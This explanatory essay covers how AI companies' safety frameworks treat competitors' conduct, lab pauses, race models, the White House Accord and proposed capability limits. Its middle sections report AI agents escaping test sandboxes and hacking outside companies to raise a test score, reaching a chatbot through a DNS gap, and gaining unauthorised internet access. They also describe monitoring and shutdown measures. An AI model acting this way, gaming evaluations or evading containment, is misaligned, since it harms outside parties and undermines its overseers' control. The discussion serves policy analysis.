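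Since April 2026, Anthropic has stated explicitly in its policy that it may pause in other circumstances. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Anthropic's threshold for "highly capable" is met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if automated research doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet it. Anthropic was still evaluating the implications, so it is unclear which of the promises in the appendix, if any, now binds it.

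### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's first framework, of December 2023, contained no comparison with competitors. The second, of April 2025, has a section headed "Marginal risk". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes High capabilities, which require safeguards before release, from Critical ones, which also require them during development. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own, on several conditions. It must

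- rigorously confirm that this has happened,
- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- announce the change publicly, and
- keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to prove it.

Anthropic's 2024 clause required a public acknowledgement of risk but set no such minimum. However, OpenAI's framework also allows competitors' conduct to affect ordinary decisions. Its internal safety group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require a public announcement when it does so.

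In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives two reasons, which also led the company to pause some training: an unreleased model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, seemed close to the Critical level for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in September the company was still applying the April 2025 text to Astra while working on a framework to codify its newer practices.

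In February 2025 Google DeepMind added a sentence to its safety framework saying that its use of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed the sentence that September, but the new version still allowed weaker security for a model whose abilities did not differ meaningfully from those of less secure public models. Google DeepMind published another version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in April 2026. That July ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, found that the framework still described security measures as fully beneficial only if the industry adopted them broadly.

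Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model's risk rating depends partly on what other models can do. A model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Suppose Meta and a rival release equally capable models in the same week, and either model would enable a terrorist group to carry out an attack. Read literally, the definition would cover neither model, because the group could use the other one instead. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the definition in practice.

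| Company | Clause on competitors | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lower its requirements if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Replaced in February 2026 by promises that depend on rivals, in force in December 2026 |
| OpenAI | May reduce safeguards on the conditions above | In force in September 2026, with a rewrite under way |
| Google DeepMind | Adoption "may depend" on the rest of the field | Removed in September 2025, though related wording remained |
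| Meta | A model is critical only if it "uniquely" enables a catastrophe | In force in October 2025 |

Microsoft and Amazon also compare their models with what is already available, but say less about how they do it. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Code of Practice seems to let a company compare its model with open-weight models when deciding how well to protect it from theft, but does not make clear whether the company can do so when deciding on other safeguards.

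### Judging a rival's model

A company using such a clause without increasing risk must correctly judge that the rival's model has passed a danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that relaxing its own safeguards would leave total risk about the same.

Companies find it hard to judge capability even in their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. A rival's published results may be incomplete, exaggerated, or based on tests that are not comparable. Even good independent tests can mislead for a while, as the first comparison of GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview did.

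Safeguards are even harder to assess from outside. Developers keep some of them secret, a model's answers do not reveal all of them, and different techniques can protect equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure their own safeguards, so they have little to compare a rival's with. The frameworks do not explain how companies would overcome these problems or what counts as a "small" or "meaningful" increase in total risk. A company that wants to cut costs or release sooner will also more readily believe that its competitor is careless.

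One company's mistake about a rival's safeguards can lead other companies to relax their own. Suppose all six companies with such clauses examine a new model from another developer, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it lacks proper safeguards. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. If that company then relaxes its own safeguards, the other five have a rival whose safeguards really are weak, and they may respond by relaxing theirs. The figures are invented, and real companies would influence one another's judgements, but the example shows how the unilateralist's curse could set off a chain reaction.

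### When the total risk would stay the same

Even if a company is right about its rival's model and safeguards, whether relaxing its own safeguards adds to the total risk depends on the kind of risk. For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which the total would stay the same.

- **Awareness.** People who want to misuse AI know about the less guarded model. If they don't, they may try a famous product first, and its weaker safeguards will then help them.
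- **Easy switching.** They can move to the less guarded model with little trouble. An open-weight model, for instance, may need expensive hardware and some skill.
- **No gain from combining models.** Having two poorly guarded models is no more useful to them than having one. This fails if, say, one is better at planning an attack and the other at writing the code for it.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. The deepfake case supports their view for casual misusers, who made millions of images with Grok even though Stable Diffusion had long been free. The first two conditions often do hold for determined criminals, but these criminals are also the most able to combine models.

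For accident risk, a rival's carelessness is almost never a good reason to lower safeguards. In the invented figures used earlier, a careful developer causes one harm per million uses and its rival causes five. If the careful developer has 100 million uses and lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, its harms rise from 100 to 500, and the rival's customers are no safer. Williams and colleagues mention bad medical advice and help with suicide as harms that grow with the number of people exposed.

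Strict safeguards can reduce total harm even if, as a company might object, they drive customers to the rival. If half the customers leave, the 50 million remaining uses cause 50 harms and the 50 million at the rival cause 250, for a total of 300. That is 200 fewer than if the company had relaxed its safeguards and kept everyone. Relaxing them would make no difference only if every customer would otherwise have left.

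Loss-of-control risk, the danger that an AI system escapes human control, also adds up across developers, so one company's dangerous system does not excuse another's. If each poorly controlled model has an independent 1% chance of causing such an event, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2% with two models and almost 10% with ten. The total would be lower if the models tended to fail in the same circumstances. But Williams and colleagues warn that it could also be higher, because several escaped systems might exchange code or reinforce one another's harmful behaviour.

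### How standards fall, and how they can rise

If one developer abandons a safeguard, every company with a clause about rivals may follow at about the same time, so the least responsible developer in effect sets the standard for all. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer limits how far it can weaken its safeguards, but it limits this very little if the other developer's model is open-weight, because users can remove that model's safeguards.

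The decline can also be too gradual for anyone to notice, as in the earlier example of ten releases that each add a little danger. Unless a regulator does it, nobody has the job of tracking the total.

Comparison with competitors can also raise safety standards. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones, so each improvement raises the minimum for the next. Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguards has a similar effect. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to let it cut precautions because a competitor has killed more people.

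Events in autumn 2026 came close to testing the clauses. GLM-5.3 became free to download in late August and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is publicly known to have cited either model as a reason to relax its safeguards. Both continued to vet customers who wanted their strongest hacking tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published days after GLM-5.3's weights, announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking and needed stronger safeguards.

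So a careless competitor does not automatically lower other companies' standards. But the American companies' best models were still clearly ahead of the downloadable ones, so their safeguards restricted capabilities that the downloadable models lacked. OpenAI also had to account for a recent accident of its own. The companies may behave differently if an unguarded model matches their best.

### The companies' reply

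Williams and colleagues concede that a company may reasonably ask why it should pay for safeguards that do not make the world noticeably safer. It could instead spend the money on safety research or on defences that protect everyone. A company that falls behind also loses influence. Amodei thinks the Race to the Top works best when the leading company sets the example. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that fixed standards could handicap developers whose competitors adopt looser ones.

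Another argument is based on honesty. GovAI's researchers think it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated Anthropic's 2026 revision, thinks the company's earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

This reply is convincing when a safeguard is expensive, a careless rival is close behind and that rival has already created the full risk. But the company that would profit from relaxing its safeguards decides whether those conditions hold, and every developer can make the same case about the others. Restraint may also hurt a company less than the argument assumes. Anthropic, for example, did not visibly lose its place in the market by withholding Mythos Preview.

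Critics of the 2026 revision were more concerned with trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the revision abandoned many previous commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic recalled that Anthropic employees had presented the original policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. This matters because a promise to be careful if others are careful can change a competitor's behaviour only if the competitor believes it, and Anthropic has now shown that it will rewrite a promise it expects to become too burdensome to keep.

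GovAI also feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Early evidence is more encouraging, though it covers only two companies over a few months. Google DeepMind raised its security standard for misuse risks two months after the revision, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, and OpenAI reportedly rewrote its policy because of its own models' abilities and behaviour.

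### "If I don't, someone else will"

All these clauses rest on an argument much older than AI. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans, and the villagers go hungry. A week later the bandits, who have begun to feel guilty, return and each take a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers still lose all their beans.

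Glover answers with what he calls the principle of divisibility: when many people together cause a harm, each is responsible for a fraction of it, even if the fraction is too small to notice. In his example, each bandit takes 100 beans, a whole lunch, in both weeks. The principle counts against the reasoning in Anthropic's 2024 clause that the company could relax its safeguards because it would add little to the risk. If weaker safeguards raise the probability of a disaster that would kill a million people by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss is 1,000 lives. That loss is no smaller even if other companies have already made the disaster more likely.

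The principle does not rebut a company's claim that its choice would change nothing. If another bandit would certainly have taken the same bean, a bandit who leaves it in the bowl does not prevent any harm. Glover accepted that this argument can succeed if only results matter, but he thought people who use it tend to overlook side effects, including their influence on others. Anthropic's safety framework, for example, gave other companies and legislators something to copy. A rival is also seldom an exact substitute. A company that relaxes its safeguards against accidents endangers its own customers, most of whom the rival might never have reached.

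Liability law deals with a harder case, in which each party can truthfully say that its own conduct made no difference. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends his career at five asbestos mines, none of which protects him. Exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Under the usual legal test, a defendant is responsible only if the harm would not have happened without its conduct. Each owner can reply that the other four mines would have made the worker ill anyway, so nobody is responsible under this test. Courts in some jurisdictions therefore abandon the test in such cases and hold every owner liable. Meta's "uniquely enable" test has the same gap, because it depends on whether the harm would occur without one particular model.

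Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar liability, for instance if several models contributed to sexual deepfakes of one person. A company that recognised a risk, added safeguards and then weakened them because of a competitor would also struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

An owner can be liable for the illness even if no single owner could have prevented it. The worker stays healthy only if at least four of the five mines protect him, so the first three owners to hand out masks achieve nothing unless a fourth does too. An owner therefore has good reason to promise masks on condition that the others provide them, and to ask for a law that requires them at every mine. The owner has much less reason to take back masks that the miners already wear, because exactly three other mines may be protecting the worker, in which case his health depends on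 these masks.

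## When one laboratory slows or pauses development

A company that withholds a finished model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, can still release it when a competitor catches up. A company that slows development gives up more, because it may have nothing comparable to release. But slowing can prevent harm that withholding cannot, since a model can escape its test environment and attack outsiders before the company decides whether to release it.

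According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused parts of its development work twice in three months.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the first pause. Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. That pause had ended by 18 August, but the company's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.

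OpenAI used the time to separate model-written code more strictly from the internet and to extend its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

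The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, an agent in training contacted a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned that training run. It also stopped training its latest models, evaluating them, and using them with tools, but ChatGPT kept working normally.

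OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause lasted 11 days, from 20 September, the day of the incident, to 1 October. According to the same document, the company's most advanced training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

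On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

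The September escape did much less damage than the one in July, and staff learned of it within minutes. This suggests that the monitoring OpenAI had extended over the summer was useful, even though containment failed again.

Displacement matters little when an accident is caused by a laboratory's own agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, so stopping them did not send anyone to another supplier. Competitors were also unlikely to start extra training runs within two weeks just because OpenAI had stopped some of its own. The main objection to such a pause is that a less careful company might be ahead when the pause ends.

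### What the competitors did

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that developers who followed the safeguards in its report would not need to pause their most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a role reversal, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, because they had internet access they were not supposed to have. 北京商报 reports that the company found three such incidents in more than 141,000 test runs, moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, and paused non-essential training. If the report is correct, Anthropic slowed some of its work too. But the article misdates OpenAI's August document, so its details need confirmation.

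No pause by Google, Meta or a Chinese developer is publicly known. Chinese developers kept publishing strong models, starting with GLM-5.3 less than two weeks after OpenAI's August announcement. Anthropic paused releases of new advanced models on 30 November, two months after OpenAI's second pause, but there is no evidence that one led to the other.

OpenAI says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost". The two pauses lasted 25 days in total and stopped only part of the company's work. OpenAI had needed only three to eleven weeks to match Mythos Preview, so 25 days could plausibly decide which company has the best model for a while. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra was among the strongest hacking models the UK's AI Security Institute tested that autumn.

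Pausing may also have benefited OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without the August pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. OpenAI was also short of computing power, and shortly before the second pause it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan for that reason, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company short of computing power loses somewhat less by pausing if it can use the idle chips to serve customers.

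### Gan's model of a three-way race

Two short pauses are little evidence of how competitors would respond if one laboratory slowed down for years. Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates their response in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a hypothetical scenario with three laboratories. The scenario begins with the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

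Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. If all three laboratories spend 50% on capability research, the period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe such as losing control of AI.

The danger comes from having a capable model in use and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge accumulates each month and reduces both dangers. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. A slower laboratory reaches each level with more safety knowledge but also spends more months there. At the speeds Gan compares, the added knowledge lowers the danger more than the extra months raise it, so delay makes the period safer.

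The laboratories also compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning it. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level.

Suppose a laboratory is considering one more month of delay. If all *N* laboratories waited a month, the danger would fall by an amount *V*. One laboratory that waits alone removes only its own part, *V*/*N*. Its delay protects its rivals too, but it counts only the benefit to itself. In return it gives up *r*, the cost of getting its reward a month later, and κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, the cost of a lower chance at the prize. It accepts the delay if *V*/*N* is at least as large as these two costs together. Multiplying everything by *N* gives Gan's condition:

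*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

The symbols have these meanings and baseline values:

- *V* is the value of a month, the fall in cumulative danger when arrival is a month later. Cumulative danger is the monthly risk added up over the whole period. A *V* of 1% a month means that it falls by 0.01.
- *N* is the number of laboratories, here 3.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%, which measures how much less a reward is worth if it comes a month later.
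- κ (kappa) is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, 0.075 a month. Each month of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08.
- π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain, here 0.5. The other half is value that the laboratories keep whoever wins, provided there is no catastrophe.

The first term, *Nr*, is 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%. The second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%. They add up to about 8.3%, so a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if *V* is at least 8.3% a month. If the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a month of delay with that *V* would lower it to about 73%.

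If a common rule makes all three laboratories slow down together, none loses ground to the others and the whole danger is counted, so delay is worthwhile when *V* is at least *r*, which is 0.25% a month. A month of delay worth 5% would be well worth taking for the three together, although each would refuse it alone.

### What one restrained laboratory achieves

Gan then fixes one laboratory's research at a lower share and calculates how the other two respond.

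| Who slows down | Research share of those who slow | Research share of the others | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 50% | 75% |
| One laboratory | 10% | 46% | 68% |
| One laboratory | 5% | 44% | 65% |
| One laboratory | 0.06% | 35% | 57% |
| All three, under a common rule | 0.06% | – | 6% |

One laboratory that almost stops its research achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would. Gan emphasises how small that share is, but if the figures were right, a single company could reduce the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, which is an enormous benefit.

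Most of that reduction does not depend on how the rivals respond. By Gan's formulas, the chance of catastrophe would be about 61% if the other two laboratories stayed at 50% research. If they sped up to the model's maximum of 95%, the chance would be about 68%, still below the original 75%. This is because Gan attributes a third of the danger to each laboratory, so one that almost stops removes nearly all of its third.

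Competitors may speed up when one laboratory slows down a little. Their chance of winning rises, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe, but speeding up by another month may also improve their chances by more than before. Which effect is stronger depends on the ratio of the prize to the value each laboratory keeps even if it loses. Near an even race between *N* laboratories, rivals slow down if this ratio is above *N*(*N* − 2) and speed up if it is below. For three laboratories the threshold is 3, the ratio Gan assumes, so rivals do not react to a very small change. The threshold rises to 8 for four laboratories and 15 for five, so slight restraint is more likely to backfire in a crowded industry.

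All these inputs are illustrative, so the direction of the results is more credible than their size. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50% research share is an assumption, and Gan chose κ so that racing laboratories would settle on it. If the danger at full speed is 25%, the threshold for accepting a month of delay falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, and a common rule lowers the risk from 25% to about 4%. If the danger is below about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed race.

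### What the model leaves out

In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole period, so the model cannot represent a two-week pause. The model also assumes that a restrained laboratory gives all its spare computing power to customers. A real company would probably use some of it for safety research, as OpenAI did when it moved safety and alignment work to its new, more secure systems first. If the company published the results, its competitors' models could become safer too.

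The model also leaves out persuasion. A rival responds only to its chances of winning and surviving. It never takes another company's restraint as evidence that the danger is greater than it thought, and its staff never press it to follow. But one of Gan's checks suggests how much a change of mind could matter. If every laboratory valued surviving without the prize three times as highly, π would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The racing laboratories would then cut research to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%, a larger improvement than one laboratory achieves by almost stopping.

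Surprisingly, in Gan's model, all laboratories would slow to the pace of a common rule if each published its findings immediately, because none could get ahead. Gan notes that in practice laboratories publish late, companies keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read what is published. The model also covers only catastrophes caused by a loss of control. It leaves out criminals who download published AI models, a major problem with image generators and hacking tools.

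### An earlier race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes a simpler contest in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The chance of disaster depends only on how careful the winner was. Additional teams and greater hostility between them generally increase the danger. In Gan's baseline, more competitors also make each laboratory less willing to wait. A laboratory demands 5.0% a month to wait when it has one rival and 10.6% when it has three.

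The two models differ most on what a single careful laboratory can achieve. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, caution by a team that loses the race prevents no harm and may let a less careful team win. In Gan's model, every laboratory adds danger while it works, so one laboratory's caution reduces the total even if a rival wins. OpenAI's summer accidents fit Gan's assumption better, because the agents did harm during development, regardless of which laboratory was ahead. Armstrong's model would fit better if the harm came from a single decisive system that nobody could later control.

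In the older model, the race also becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut precautions. Gan cites a 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, which finds that a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. The two findings are compatible because publishing progress can intensify a race with no agreed limit, while companies that have agreed on a limit need to see whether the others are keeping to it.

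### Who wants to slow down, and who does not

More than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the American government to support an international system that could slow AI development. It cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no single company could slow down alone. In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary joint pause with rival companies.

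Helen Toner, who had earlier proposed using the time before a capability spreads to prepare defences, welcomed OpenAI's August pause as a possible guide for others. She argued that developers should pace their work by taking as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than by delaying for a fixed time.

Opponents of a slowdown fear that China would take the lead. President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping in September to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead and meant to stay there. A great deal of money is also at stake, as Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

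Competition from China is a weak argument against pauses as short as OpenAI's. The AI Security Institute estimated in July that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, were at least four months behind at hacking. Even if OpenAI had stopped all its work for 25 days, it would have lost only about a fifth of that lead. The argument is much stronger against the common rule in Gan's model, which stretches an 18-month period to 69 months. Gan's calculation leaves out foreign competitors, but if the rule bound only American companies, Chinese ones would have more than four extra years to overtake them.

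Some people fear careless domestic companies for the same reason. This concern was part of Anthropic's argument for making some of its safety promises depend on what competitors do. A domestic law could remove much of this problem, but not the problem of competition with China.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that safety research takes time, and that if developers do not have enough of it to make each generation of AI safe before building the next, they may lose control of AI and humanity could die out. He thinks anyone who considers this a realistic possibility but opposes any serious slowing is in effect planning for humanity to die if there is not enough time. He therefore wants governments and companies to "build the brakes" now, so they can slow down if the evidence worsens.

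Carlsmith distinguishes two ways for one company to hold back. It can "burn a lead", using its advantage to work on safety without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race. Burning a lead gives the company only as much time as the lead allows, and dropping out doesn't stop other developers' dangerous work. But a cautious company can do either without anyone else's agreement. Both options also carry less risk than international limits of concentrating power over AI in a few hands, which is one of his main worries about such limits. He also worries about losing ground to authoritarian governments, about a political backlash, and about progress that builds up during a pause and then arrives faster than society can adapt.

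Axios describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks this may be too pessimistic. In his invented example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, you have a reason to rush too. If it holds back, rushing cuts the chance of survival from 90% to 50%, so it makes sense only if you value a world led by your country more than 1.8 times as highly as one with shared influence. Both racing and restraint can therefore be stable, and which one results depends partly on what each side expects the other to do.

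In Gan's model, restraint is not stable without enforcement, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again even if the others stayed slow. One reason Gan's conclusion differs from Carlsmith's is that Gan's laboratories lose only their own business in a catastrophe, while Carlsmith's players lose everything. Carlsmith's hopeful case is more plausible if the people in charge fear extinction and believe their rivals do too. He acknowledges that a competitor who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush anyway.

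### The White House Accord

The day after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an independent auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results.

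The Accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audits. It also does not limit the speed of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Gan calculates that if such an agreement led every laboratory to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the laboratories did not respond by putting 75% of their computing power into capability research. Even so, a modest duty on every laboratory can reduce the risk slightly more than one laboratory almost stopping, which leaves the chance at 57%. But the Accord does not require any particular amount of safety research, so its actual effect could be much smaller.

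### A shared limit on capability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more ambitious agreement on 22 November. Companies would limit how capable their models may become, measured by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The score applies to pretraining, the first stage, before a model practises tasks by reinforcement learning. A perplexity of 2 means roughly that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely next word fragments.

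The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that OpenAI measures its models' loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on private code that it keeps out of the training data. The company reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. Its models began solving open problems in mathematics once the loss reached about 0.76. Under the proposal, companies would not pass a first limit until they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough.

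On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported limits on how far AI can surpass people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

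Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He published his company's loss figures but noted that each company tests on different code, so their scores are not comparable. He also warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". For example, OpenAI's older models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index because o1 improved after pretraining.

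This objection seems decisive against using perplexity as the only measure. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which a limit on pretraining would not have required. Perplexity could still be one of several measures if outsiders tested every company's models on the same secret text. In reply, Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories. Neither of OpenAI's essays mentions outside checks, and without them a company could secretly exceed the limit. Companies would be tempted to do so because, in Gan's model, a hidden advance still improves a company's chance of winning when everyone else keeps to a limit.

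### The antitrust obstacle

Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree to delay better models, even if they sincerely want to. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing on prices or agreeing to limit what they produce, and a agreement to delay better models can look much the same to customers. It could also benefit the market leaders, who would have less to fear from a rival's next product.

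Antitrust law leaves some room for cooperation. Gan cites Department of Justice guidance under which qualifying joint research and industry standards projects get a "rule of reason" assessment, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. Safety standards fit that approach more easily than a joint decision to release nothing. But the law firm Crowell & Moring, which Gan also cites, says even the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns, although it only has the companies meet regularly to set standards.

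A statutory limit would avoid most of this difficulty, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than an agreement among themselves. The Accord says it may make sense to turn its four steps into law over time. Those steps would then bind every developer the law covered, but they would not limit how fast each could develop new models.
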